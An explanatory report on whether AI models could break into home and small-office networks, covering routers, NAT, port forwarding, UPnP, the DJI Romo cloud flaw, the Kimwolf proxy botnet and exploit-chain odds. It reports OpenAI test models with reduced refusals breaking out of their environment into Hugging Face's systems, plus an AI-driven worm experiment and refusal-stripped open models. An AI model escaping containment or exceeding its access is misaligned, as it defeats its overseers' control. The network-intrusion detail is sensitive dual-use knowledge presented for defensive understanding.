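# Could a frontier AI model break into a home or small-office network?

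## What is on a home or small-office network, and what would count as compromising it?

A home network is the set of devices in a household that share one internet connection. Breaking into it means gaining control of some of those devices, or of the accounts people reach through them, without the owner's permission. People have done this for decades, many of them using tools written by others. By 2026, AI models could do some of this work with little human direction. In the middle of that year, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about models that hack into networks on their own. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* on Schneier on Security, found their statement more measured than the headlines about it and their advice mostly familiar.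 The agencies were addressing organisations, but an ordinary house or a five-person office has different equipment and usually nobody whose job is to monitor it.

### What sits behind the router

A home's internet connection comes from the provider over fibre, cable, a telephone wire or a mobile signal, and ends at a router. *Recommended Cybersecurity Requirements for Consumer-Grade Router Products* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines a consumer-grade router as one meant for homes that the customer can install. The report calls routers the gatekeepers of the network because they pass data between the devices in the house and the internet. In most homes, the router also runs the Wi-Fi. A router can come with a phone app and a service on the maker's own computers, and a flaw in either could give an attacker a way to manage the router. A household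 that leases its router from the internet provider may also share management of it with the provider.

According to EIA's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), a table from the US government's survey of household energy use, about 96% of the country's 132.5 million homes have a television, 92% a smartphone, 74% a laptop, 66% a streaming device, 62% a printer or scanner and 36% a smart speaker. Some of those televisions and printers will not be online. Parks Associates' *The connected home has entered its replacement era* gives an average of 17.8 connected devices for homes with internet access, only slightly more than in recent years. Smart-home devices are less common. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 18% of US adults said they had a smart doorbell, 13% a robot vacuum and 11% a smart thermostat. Pew counted only devices that use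 AI, so these figures leave out simpler connected ones.

Cameras and televisions usually join the Wi-Fi. Bulbs and sensors often use short-range radio instead, and *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild* (2020) lists Zigbee, Z-Wave and Bluetooth Low Energy as the common systems. A hub relays their messages to the rest of the network. These bulbs and sensors may have no internet address of their own, so a remote attacker would have to reach them through the hub.

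*Your Smart Home Can't Keep a Secret* (2019) divides the smart home into four parties: the device, the company that provides its service, the gateway (typically the router) and the user. The service company is easy to forget. When someone at work checks their doorbell camera on a phone, the video often passes through the maker's servers, so the home's security depends partly on those servers, even if they are in another country.

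Some devices are maintained much better than others. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Schneier explained that phones and computers are secure because Apple, Google and Microsoft employ engineers who design for security and patch flaws when somebody finds them. Cheap gadgets get much less of this work. Fagan and colleagues treat updates to a router's built-in software as part of managing it, so Schneier's further claim that owners cannot patch a home router and must replace it is too strong as a general rule, though fair for models whose makers have abandoned them. Poorly maintained devices are still common. Kimwolf, a botnet (a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's control), took in more than 2 million devices, most of them off-brand Android television boxes.

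### What a small office adds

A small office often has the same kind of router and printer as a home. It also has shared storage for everyone's files, a way for staff to connect remotely, one or two computers that the business needs for bookings or payroll, and email hosted by a cloud company.

Shared storage gathers the valuable files in one place. Remote access gives the office an entry point that is deliberately reachable from the internet, which most homes don't have. Cloud email is hosted outside the office, but whoever controls the mailbox can often reset the passwords of other accounts, so an intruder could seriously harm the business without touching its network.

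A small office usually has no security staff. IDC, a research firm, surveyed 2,200 small and medium-sized businesses in eight markets. Help Net Security's *Cyber threats push SMBs to spend more on security* (2026) reports that these firms tend to handle security as part of general IT work, document few procedures, and do much of their security work after an incident. Among micro businesses, the smallest firms surveyed, 84% said they were unprepared for AI-related threats or had taken only early steps.

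In the British *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Among businesses of all sizes, 43% reported an incident and 38% reported phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or a click. Most businesses that reported an incident had therefore received phishing messages, but many of those messages may have fooled nobody, so these figures are a poor guide to how often attackers got in.

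### From a flaw to a foothold

Suppose a family has a Wi-Fi camera over the front door. A mistake in its firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, cameras and printers, lets a stranger get past the login page. That mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. A factory password that the family never changed would also be a vulnerability, in the camera's configuration.

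To use the flaw, someone has to find a method that works on this model of camera, which is called an exploit. The vulnerability is a zero-day until the maker issues a fix. Even then, the family's camera is no safer until the fix is installed, which may never happen on a neglected device.

An attacker who runs the exploit successfully has initial access, the first foothold on a device or account that belongs to the target. The camera may hold little of interest, but the family's tax returns are on a laptop. Going from the camera to the laptop is called lateral movement. It needs a different method because the laptop runs different software, which its maker patches, and the camera exploit is almost certainly useless against it. An end-to-end attack includes every step from the first contact with the household to getting the tax returns.

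The attacker could be a person, an AI system, or a person using one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and act again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and a way to divide up work. A token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, and it serves as a measure of effort and cost.

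In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier says that smaller, cheaper models can perform as well as frontier models if they have a sophisticated harness, his term for the scaffold. He also thinks OpenAI almost certainly used simple harnesses in the hacking tests it ran on its models in July 2026. If he is right on both counts, a disappointing test result may be due as much to the scaffold as to the model.

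### Where the attack starts and how far it gets

An attacker who wants the tax returns could begin in any of four places, and the starting position largely decides which obstacles they meet.

- On the internet, knowing perhaps only the household's public address. The router normally turns away connections that nobody inside asked for, so the camera may be out of reach from here however bad its firmware is.
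- Inside the local network. A guest with the Wi-Fi password is in this position, and so is malicious software already running on a family member's computer. A researcher who plugs an agent into the network as a test starts here too, with the router's outer defence already behind them.
- In a device maker's cloud service. From here the attacker can send commands to the camera through the connection that the camera itself keeps open to its maker.
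- In contact with a person, by email, telephone or message. The attacker then tries to get someone in the family to give up a password or run a program.

How much the attacker achieves also varies, from next to nothing to everything. The table lists five levels of compromise for the same house.

| Level of compromise | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| A list of devices | Knowledge that there is a camera, a laptop and a printer, perhaps with makers and software versions, but control of none of them |
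| Control of one device | The camera's picture, and a base from which to try the others |
| Control of the router | Power over where the household's traffic goes, though encryption still hides the contents of most of it |
| Access to personal computers and accounts | The tax returns, the email, and the ability to act as a family member online |
| Lasting control of the network | A way back in after the family restarts its devices, changes a password or replaces the camera |

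An attacker can reach these levels in any order. For example, one who tricks a parent into entering an email password on a fake page has reached a personal account without learning that the camera exists. The lowest level is less impressive than it sounds when the attacker starts inside the network, because ordinary household software routinely lists nearby printers and televisions.

Two cases from 2026 show why "the AI hacked a home network" conveys little unless we also know where the attacker started and what they reached. Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* (2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers also accepted his credentials for other people's vacuums. He could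 reach about 7,000 of them in 24 countries and see cleaning maps, battery levels and, in some cases, live camera and microphone feeds. He started from DJI's cloud, where he had a legitimate account, and reached at most one device in each home. He never had to get past anyone's router, and Tech Times does not report that he reached any laptops. Because the flaw was in DJI's servers, the company could fix it for every customer at once.

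In an experiment that Scripps News reported in October 2026, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic built a sealed network of eight simulated Android devices and put a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one of them. An AI model controlled the worm, which reached all eight devices in four of five trials when the model was GLM-5.2. The worm started inside the network, with one device already compromised, and took control of several more. Nobody directed it from step to step, so the experiment is much stronger evidence of autonomy than the vacuum case. It is weak evidence that a model can break in, because the researchers had left the devices without passwords and acknowledged that this made the hacking step easy.

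The same headline could describe both stories. Neither the programmer nor the worm had to get through a household router from the internet, and neither took over a personal computer.

### This house, or any house

It also matters whether the attacker is targeting one particular household. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar had about 100 agents attack his own online accounts in September 2026, giving them little more than his name. In five hours they got into five accounts, three through software flaws in his own old side projects and two by guessing passwords. They found no zero-day in anyone else's products, and they did not get into his main email, his password manager or his bank. An attacker who cared about Shankar in particular would have gained little. However, he was testing accounts, not a home network, and he kept the instructions simple to imitate an unsophisticated attacker,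 so a more careful effort might have gone further.

An attacker who will accept any victim has an easier job, because they can move on when a target resists. Whoever ran Kimwolf probably didn't care whose television boxes they were. The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*, which relays a Reuters investigation, describes agents that tried more than 1,200 company websites and got into roughly one in ten. Most were online shops, and the rate for homes could be quite different. In Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK's SMEs are breached* (2026), the British minister Liz Lloyd says ordinary criminals also look for easy opportunities, so a firm of any size can become a target if it lacks basic protections.

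### What a model can do and what the public can get

Developers put safeguards on their models, such as refusals and filters, to stop them from helping with attacks. Tests of hacking ability usually run with those safeguards off, because testers can't judge a model's skill from a refusal. The results therefore measure the model's capability, not what a member of the public could get from it by opening an account and asking.

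The models an AI company tests can differ widely from those its customers can use. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's statement, which the security firm GRC quotes in its podcast notes, said the models were running with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". At least one was a pre-release model, and NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026) called them significantly more powerful than the commercial models then available to consumers. When Hugging Face's staff turned to hosted models for help investigating the break-in, they faced the same restrictions as ordinary customers. The guardrails blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes Hugging Face's account, notes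 that the company switched to a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

GLM-5.2 is an open model, so anyone can download it and run it without a company enforcing a policy on its use. Shankar's agents ran on open models that somebody had modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Schneier argued on Schneier on Security in July 2026 that open models, especially in groups, are just as good as frontier ones, and that having hosted models report malicious requests to the authorities would gain a few months at best. He gives no measurements to show that open models are as good, and NPR's description of the OpenAI models suggests that the best systems inside the labs were ahead of anything publicly available. But an attacker does not need the best system for every house, since breaking into a camera that still has its factory password requires little capability from the model.

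## What stands between the internet and the devices inside?

The main barrier to an attacker on the internet is the router, which discards incoming messages that no device inside requested. Once a message is discarded, the attacker's skill makes no difference, whether the attacker is a person or a frontier model. An attack from the internet therefore starts with a search for exceptions, where the router lets unrequested messages through, and some homes have many more of these than others.

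### One request out, one request in

Most internet providers give a household one public address, which belongs to the router. The router gives each device in the home a private address. Krebs on Security (2026) lists the three ranges of addresses reserved for this purpose. Homes and offices everywhere use the same ranges, so a private address doesn't identify a device outside its own network. The router uses network address translation (NAT) to let many devices share one public address.

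Suppose someone opens their bank's website on the family laptop.

1. The laptop sends a request to the bank's server. The request carries the laptop's private address, say 192.168.1.20, and a port number, 50112, which separates this conversation from the laptop's others.
2. The router replaces the private address with the household's public one, 203.0.113.7, and the port with one of its own, 61004. It records the swap as a row in a table.
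3. The bank's server replies to 203.0.113.7 at port 61004, the only return address it has.
4. The router finds the matching row, puts the laptop's address and port back, and passes the reply on.
5. Once the conversation has ended, or has been silent for a while, the router deletes the row.

Now a stranger's program sends a connection request to 203.0.113.7 to look for a camera. No device inside the network started this connection, so the table has no row for it, and nothing in the request shows whether it should go to the camera, the laptop or the printer. The router drops the request, usually without replying.

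The router's firewall would have dropped the request anyway. A firewall is a set of rules about which traffic may pass, and the usual home rule admits replies to connections started by devices inside the network and discards everything else. NAT has a similar effect as a side effect of sharing an address. People often treat the two as one thing because they overlap with ordinary addresses, but with the newer addresses described below, only the firewall blocks unsolicited traffic.

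This arrangement protects badly made devices from strangers who scan the internet for them, but the protection has large gaps. If the parent visits a malicious website, the router lets the harmful page in because it arrives as a reply. Traffic between two devices in the house never passes through the outer firewall. The router also has to process whatever arrives from the internet, so a stranger may be able to exploit a flaw in its software. *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), a U.S. Justice Department announcement, lists Wi-Fi routers, web cameras and digital video recorders among the typical victims of four botnets that had hijacked more than three million devices in total.

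### The exceptions

Every exception exists because somebody needed to get in from outside.

A router's settings page normally opens only for devices on its own network. Remote administration makes the page available from the internet too, so that the owner or a technician can fix the network from elsewhere. Anyone who scans for the login page can then find it, and could take control of the router if it still has its factory password or the page has a flaw. Few households need remote administration, and switching it off in the router's settings blocks access to the page from the internet. On a leased router, the provider's own management channel may stay open.

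A port forwarding rule is a permanent row that a person adds to the NAT table by hand. It sends any request that arrives at a chosen port to a chosen device. People use it to run a game server, to watch a camera without the maker's service, or to reach the office's shared storage from home. Anyone on the internet can then reach the device, much as they can reach a company's web server, but nobody is looking after it. Deleting the rule closes the opening, but rules often stay in place after they are no longer needed. Each rule names a private address, so if the router later gives that address to another device, the rule may expose the new device instead.

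Many routers let devices open ports automatically, through a setting usually labelled UPnP. A game console or calling app may need incoming connections, and most families would never find the right settings page to allow them manually. The router typically requires no password for these requests, so malicious software already inside the network can open a port as easily as a console can. Switching UPnP off closes this path but causes trouble with some games and calls.

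A small office may also run a remote-access service for its staff. Closing the service would eliminate the risk it creates, but a business that depends on it will not do that. The business can instead put the service behind a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts connections and admits only people who log in, and require a second proof of identity besides the password. Strangers can still reach the VPN software itself, so someone has to keep it updated.

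NAT became common because the older system of internet addresses ran short. IPv6, the newer system, has enough for every bulb and laptop to have a public address, so NAT no longer hides them and protection from incoming connections depends on the firewall. The setting to check is the router's IPv6 firewall, which should block those connections. Even with the firewall off, an attacker has to find the device. A single home network normally has 2^64 possible IPv6 addresses, about 18 quintillion, and a program that tried a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. But a device reveals its address to every server it contacts, so an attacker who runs one of those servers can skip the search.

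The last exception requires no opening in the firewall. A doorbell or vacuum connects to its maker's servers and keeps the connection open, so the router's connection table always has an entry for it. When the owner taps a button on a phone at work, the command goes to the maker's servers, which send it down the open connection as if it were a reply, so customers don't have to set up port forwarding. Ordinary firewall settings can't distinguish the owner's commands from those that someone else gets the maker's servers to send. The owner can switch off the device's cloud features, if it works without them, or block it from the internet.

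### Through the maker's cloud: the DJI Romo

The DJI Romo vacuums that Sammy Azdoufal reached in February 2026 used this kind of connection. Each robot sent its messages to a broker, a server that sorts messages by subject and passes them to whoever has subscribed. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication that covers DJI, explains that DJI's broker failed to check which subjects each customer was allowed to read. Azdoufal presented the digital token for his own vacuum, which proved that he was a customer, and the broker let him read the messages from every other customer's machine.

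In The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a reporter watched Azdoufal's laptop catalogue 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes and collect more than 100,000 of their messages. Every three seconds, the robots reported which rooms they were cleaning and what obstacles they had met. Azdoufal could reach more than 10,000 devices, counting DJI's home power stations, which used the same servers. The reporter wondered whether the AI coding assistant had invented the robots, so he got the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing. With that 14-digit number, Azdoufal, who was in another country, correctly reported that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and then produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

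That check is strong evidence of the data leak, but the evidence about strangers' cameras is weaker. By the day of the demonstration, DJI had restricted that kind of access, and Azdoufal could not see or hear through the colleague's robot, or drive it. He showed the reporter video from his own robot without entering its security PIN, and said he had tested remote control with a friend. DJI conceded that the flaw created a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video, but said its investigation had found actual cases to be extremely rare.

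DJI also stressed that it had always encrypted the traffic between the vacuums and its servers. DroneXL calls this true but irrelevant, because encryption protects messages on their way to the server, and Azdoufal was reading them after they arrived, as a customer the server had accepted. A better router or a stronger Wi-Fi password would not have helped the owners either.

Only DJI could make the repair, and it released a first patch on 8 February and a second on 10 February because the first had not reached all of its servers. DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of robots still reporting. On 17 February, DroneXL wrote that at least one further vulnerability remained open. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI later said that it had fully resolved the original issue and had found no evidence that anyone misused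 customers' data. It paid Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneXL (2026).

Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), a security company's blog post, credits Claude Code with helping Azdoufal take apart DJI's phone app, extract his token and build a replacement for the app. Azdoufal leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company and says he is not a security professional. Malwarebytes concludes that such tools let many more people probe household devices, and Popular Science raises the same concern. That seems right, but in this case the AI did the tedious reading and programming, and the flaw then became apparent without anyone having to exploit it. DJI says that two independent researchers reported the same vulnerability and that its own staff had found it in January, which Azdoufal doubts. If two researchers did report it, at least one person besides Azdoufal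 found it, possibly without an AI.

The case also makes the distinction between reaching any home and reaching a chosen one less clear. Azdoufal reached whichever homes had this vacuum, but he could single one out with just a serial number. He obtained the vacuum's data but did not gain a way to attack other devices.

Criminals have exploited similar weaknesses. Malwarebytes reports that in 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities and used them to shout slurs through the speakers and chase pets. The vacuums had a PIN, but only the phone app checked it, not the server or the vacuum itself, so anyone who bypassed the app also bypassed the PIN.

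### Through a rented connection: Kimwolf

Kimwolf's operators got behind home routers on a far larger scale, with the help of residential proxy services, a legal-looking industry. These services sell customers the use of other people's home connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a house in whatever country or city they choose. The service needs a device inside each house to relay the traffic, often a phone with a game or free VPN app that contains a hidden relay program, or a cheap television box that came with one installed. Like the Romo, the relay keeps an outgoing connection open, and the router lets the replies in.

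Normally the relay passes a customer's request on to a website. Kimwolf's operators became customers and sent requests back into the home network. Most proxy companies had tried to prevent this by refusing requests for private addresses. Benjamin Brundage, the student who founded the security firm Synthient, told Krebs on Security that the operators got around the block by using domain names that resolved to private addresses.

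Attackers who could reach a device still had to take control of it, but here that was trivial. Brundage bought several of the television box models most common in the botnet. Nearly all had left the factory with a debugging feature switched on that gave anyone who could connect full control without a login. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates that the operators scanned and took over a vulnerable box within minutes of it joining the proxy pool. In many homes the relay and the victim were the same box, so the operators could rent a connection through it and install their program on it.

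They could also move from one device to another. Krebs on Security describes a hypothetical house guest whose phone contains a hidden relay program. The family shares the Wi-Fi password, the phone joins the network, and the home's internet connection becomes available for rent on a proxy service. By the time the guest leaves, the family's digital photo frame and television box are part of the botnet. Each step matches something Brundage observed.

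Synthient sells data about proxy networks, so it had a commercial reason to find this alarming, but other sources support its central claim that the operators reached devices behind home routers. Riley Kilmer of Spur, a company in the same business, tested the finding and confirmed that IPIDEA, the largest of these services, and its resellers had allowed unfiltered access to local networks. The most persuasive support came from IPIDEA's security officer, who admitted that an old testing module could be abused to reach internal resources and said the company had blocked it. The Justice Department later alleged that Kimwolf had infected devices that are "traditionally 'firewalled' from the rest of the internet".

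The operators mostly used the boxes to knock websites offline, relay other people's traffic and earn money from app installations. Krebs on Security warns that an attacker with this access could change a router's settings to redirect the family's browsing, but does not report that Kimwolf did this. In this report's terms, the operators began on the internet, rented a position inside the local network, and took control of one or a few devices in each home. A criminal who wanted a particular family's tax returns would have needed that family to have a relay running at the right moment, and the services let customers choose a city but not a house.

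IPIDEA patched its service on 28 December 2025, but the television boxes and the demand for home connections are still there. A month after the patch, Google took down domains belonging to IPIDEA, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets. Krebs on Security (2026) reported at the time that public disclosure had slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several newer botnets had copied its way of spreading. In research updated in August, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described a newer version of Kimwolf built to survive takedowns. In November, Krebs on Security reported that Google and its partners had dismantled a separate botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes that came with malicious relay software.

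### How many homes have a gap?

The size of Kimwolf is uncertain. Synthient put it above two million devices, while XLab, a Chinese security firm, said at least 1.8 million. The Justice Department said over a million in a May 2026 text carried by Alaska Native News. Prosecutors may have preferred a figure they could defend in court. Counting internet addresses overstates the size because providers keep reassigning them. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week for a botnet of roughly two million devices.

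The Justice Department said that hundreds of thousands of the devices in the four botnets were in the United States. Even if that meant just under a million devices, each in a different home, they would be in less than 1% of the country's 132.5 million homes. This is a rough ceiling on the share of homes that had devices in these particular botnets in March 2026, not the share that the criminals could have entered.

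Synthient also found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a login. That figure can't be applied to homes in general, because the pool consisted largely of the kind of device that has this problem. In a more independent test in 2025, South Korea's consumer watchdog examined six brands of robot vacuum and found serious flaws in three Chinese models, while Samsung's and LG's did well, Malwarebytes reports. Six products are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result suggests that the choice of brand matters.

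None of these figures gives the share of households with an exposed administration page, a factory password, outdated firmware or a router that its maker no longer supports. These shares are hard to measure. A scan of the internet can count administration pages that respond, but testing whether the factory password still works means logging in to a stranger's router, which is illegal in many countries. Scans often can't detect firmware versions, and they miss devices behind NAT entirely, although Kimwolf showed that those devices matter. Any single percentage for "vulnerable homes" therefore probably covers only what was easiest to count.

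### Flat networks and guest networks

Most homes have a flat network, in which every device can send messages to every other. This lets a phone find the printer or play a film on the television. It also lets an attacker who controls the television box try to break into the laptop next, because no router rule blocks traffic between them.

Many routers offer a guest network, a second Wi-Fi network whose devices can reach the internet but not the main network. Malwarebytes recommends putting smart devices there, and Unit 42 advises organisations to treat Android television boxes as untrusted and keep them apart from everything else. An attacker who takes over a box on the guest network still controls a device inside the house, but can't directly reach a laptop on the main network unless the router's separation has a flaw.

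The common advice to put visitors on the guest network conflicts with the common advice to put smart devices there. A family that follows both puts a visitor's phone on the same network as the photo frame, which is the situation Kimwolf needed. A third network fixes this, as does a setting on some routers that stops guest devices from communicating with one another. That setting also breaks things people like, such as playing music from a phone through a speaker on the same network.

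Putting devices on a separate network limits what an attacker can reach after compromising the first one, which matters most when the attacker is after the laptop. It doesn't protect against access through the maker's cloud. A Romo on a guest network would still have sent its floor plan to DJI, and so to Azdoufal. Separation also wouldn't have helped with a television box that was itself the relay.

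### Updates, the end of support, and the law

The Romo owners had nothing to install. A firmware fix helps only the devices that install it, and automatic updates save owners from having to remember to install it themselves.

No setting can make up for missing security fixes. When a manufacturer ends support for a router, the router keeps working and the owner may not notice, but vulnerabilities discovered afterwards are never fixed. An attacker can use a published flaw instead of finding a new one, so even a modest model or an old script may be enough if the flaw is reachable. The usual answer is to replace the router. For the television boxes, Synthient advises owners to wipe or destroy them.

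Governments have started to put more of this burden on manufacturers. Britain's product-security law took effect in April 2024 and, according to Malwarebytes, was the first in the world to ban default passwords on smart devices. It also requires makers to state how long a product will receive security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. By December 2027, connected products sold in the EU will have to meet security requirements from the design stage, and makers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Fines can reach €15 million. The American equivalent, a label called the Cyber Trust Mark, is voluntary.

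These rules should reduce the number of easy targets, but slowly, because people keep routers and cameras for years and the main European duties apply to products that reach the market after the deadline. The two cases also show where the rules might fall short. A ban on default passwords doesn't address a box that accepts commands with no password at all, though the broader European requirements ought to. Enforcement may be harder against a no-name brand that sells through an online marketplace, and Malwarebytes doubts that fines will affect a distant manufacturer that ignores regulators. As for the Romo, DJI says it holds certificates under two European security standards for connected products. The company gives no dates, so the certificates may have come after the flaw, but a test that focuses on the device could easily pass a vacuum whose weakness is in a server.

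### Two houses with the same router

Two families could buy the same supported router and set up their networks differently. One has remote administration and UPnP off, no forwarded ports, automatic updates on, and its smart devices on a separate network. The other forwards a port to an old camera, leaves the router's settings page open to the internet, and connects a no-name TV box to the same network as its other devices.

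| Where the attacker starts | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|
| On the internet | Finds little to attack except the router's own software | Can try the camera and the router's login page, and perhaps rent a connection through the television box |
| Inside, on a visitor's phone | Can't reach the laptop if the phone is on the guest network | Can reach every device, including one that needs no login |
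| In a maker's cloud | Reaches that maker's devices, but is cut off from the laptop | Reaches that maker's devices, and might go on from them to the laptop |
| In contact with a person | Router settings give little protection | Router settings give little protection |

For an attacker on the internet, the difference between these houses probably matters more than the difference between one frontier model and the next. To get into the first house, a model would need a working exploit for an up-to-date router, a flaw in some company's cloud, or a mistake by someone in the family. In the second, the sort of script that Kimwolf's operators were running in 2025 might be enough to take over the television box. Getting from there to the laptop would take a different method.

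## Why is finding a vulnerability not the same as breaking in?

Far more vulnerabilities become public than attackers are known to use. *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, while attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. The article also cites a claim from separate research that attackers have exploited just 1% of the flaws AI discovered.

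The unused flaws may still be dangerous. Criminals need only a few good ones, and nobody sees every attack. By Google's count, half of the flaws that AI probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. But one reason flaws go unused is that a flaw alone doesn't give anyone control of a device. A flaw in a family's front-door camera is useful to a stranger only if several other conditions are met.

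### What has to be true of the camera

The camera must be running a firmware version that contains the flaw. Two cameras of the same model can differ because one family installed last month's update and the other didn't, and an attacker often can't tell from outside which camera has the update. Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for zero-days, built a chain of two exploits that took full control of a Pixel 9 phone without its owner touching anything. The chain relied on a flaw in Dolby software that was present across Android until it was patched in January 2026, so its first step fails on a phone with that patch. Frequent updates cause a similar problem for people attacking Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. According to Trend Micro, a security company that runs hacking contests, a contestant may spend weeks on an exploit and then find that it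 doesn't work on the latest version.

The attacker also needs a way to send data to the flawed part of the camera. The router usually stops anyone on the internet from doing this, apart from the exceptions described earlier. Even an attacker inside the network can't exploit the flaw if it is in a feature that the family never switched on.

An attacker may also have to get past a login. Much of a camera's software responds only to someone who has entered the password, so a stranger can't use a flaw there without the password or a second flaw that bypasses it. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) describes an example from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into products for prize money. One contestant used four bugs, including one that bypassed the login, to take over a Philips Hue Bridge, the hub for a brand of smart bulbs.

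The exploit has to work on the target's particular hardware, and how hard that is depends on the type of flaw. In a command injection, the device runs part of the attacker's input as a command. The same input may work on several models, whatever processor they have. Exploits for memory flaws depend more on the exact device. In these flaws, a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. To gain control, the attacker must arrange the excess so that the processor runs the attacker's instructions, which usually requires knowing where things are in memory. Those positions vary with the processor and the firmware version, and on better-protected devices they change every time the program starts. When Google Project Zero adapted its Dolby exploit to the Pixel 10, most of the changes involved recalculating positions for the new phone's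 version of the same software. The team found this fairly straightforward, but it already had a working exploit and could examine the new phone's software.

The attempt must also leave the camera working. A memory exploit that goes slightly wrong usually crashes the program. Some devices restart the program within seconds, so the attacker can try again. Others hang until somebody unplugs them, and a family whose camera keeps hanging may return it.

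Finally, exploiting the flaw may not give the attacker the access they need. The program with the flaw may have few rights on the camera, so the attacker would need another flaw to control the whole device. If the camera is on a guest network, it may also have no route to the laptop. That would hinder an attacker who wants the tax returns, but not one who only wants to watch the front door.

### Working without the source code or a spare camera

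Researchers who study open-source software can read its source code, build their own copy and watch it run. Consumer devices are usually harder to study because makers rarely publish all of their firmware's source code. An attacker gets the compiled version, a long series of processor instructions, and has to work out what it does. Some makers also encrypt their update files, so someone may have to open a camera and read the firmware from its memory chip before the search for flaws can begin.

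Many routers and cameras also use different processors from ordinary computers. An attacker can run the device's firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates another processor, but the firmware may stop if hardware it needs, such as a lens or radio, is missing. An exploit developed in an emulator can still fail on the real device, where memory and timing are slightly different.

Having a copy of the target to test on makes the biggest difference. An attacker who has the same model of camera can crash it repeatedly, inspect it after each crash, and attack the family's camera only when the exploit is reliable. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the target itself, and may learn nothing from a failed attempt except that the camera didn't respond. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties with the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating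 system. A change of version or settings can require a different exploit, and the attacker learns very little from a crash.

A determined attacker can get around much of this. Many makers publish their firmware online, a second-hand camera is cheap, and an AI model can do much of the tedious reading, as Claude Code did with DJI's phone app. But a model needs somebody's help to open a camera and attach wires to it. The attacker also has to know which camera to buy, and it may be hard to find out over the internet which one a particular house uses.

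### The arithmetic of chains

The camera has to meet six conditions. Suppose that moving on to the laptop adds a seventh, and that each holds with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The probability that all seven hold is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

or 48%. Every step looks like a good bet, yet the attack fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

But attackers can usually try more than once. If a step works half the time, the chance of it failing five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so it succeeds within five tries 97% of the time. A chain of seven such steps succeeds in 1 attempt out of 128 with a single try at each step, but about 80% of the time with up to five tries at each. This favours AI agents, because repeating a failed step takes some more tokens but no human patience.

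The calculation assumes that each try has an independent chance of working. This is true only when failures are due to chance, such as a wrong guess about where something is in memory. A structural failure has a cause that persists between tries. For example, if the family has already installed the fix, the exploit will fail every time.

A short formula separates the two. Let *q* be the probability that the route is open at all, and *p* the probability that one try works if it is. The probability of success within *n* tries is

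*q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the whole approaches *q*, so more tries can't raise the attacker's chance of success above *q*. If 30% of cameras of this model lack the fix and the exploit works half the time on those, an attacker who picks a camera at random succeeds 15% of the time with one try, 29% with five, and 30% with a million. After five failures on the same camera, the chance that it lacks the fix falls from 30% to about 1%, and the attacker would do better to look for another way in.

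Most of the camera's six conditions can fail in either way.

| Condition | A failure that another try may fix | A failure that it won't fix |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is in the installed version | None while the version stays the same | The family has installed the fix |
| The attacker can reach it | The camera is briefly offline | The router discards the request |
| It needs no login | A password guess is wrong, and the camera allows more | The flaw is behind a login the attacker can't pass |
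| The exploit works on this hardware | Memory is arranged differently this time | The exploit is for another processor |
| The device survives | The program crashes and restarts | The camera hangs until someone unplugs it |
| The access leads somewhere | The laptop is asleep | The camera is on a separate network with no route to the laptop |

An attacker can sometimes overcome a structural failure by switching to a different flaw or device, or by emailing someone in the family. A skilled attacker notices when an approach can't work and moves on. An agent that can't recognize this may use up its whole token budget trying to exploit a flaw that isn't there.

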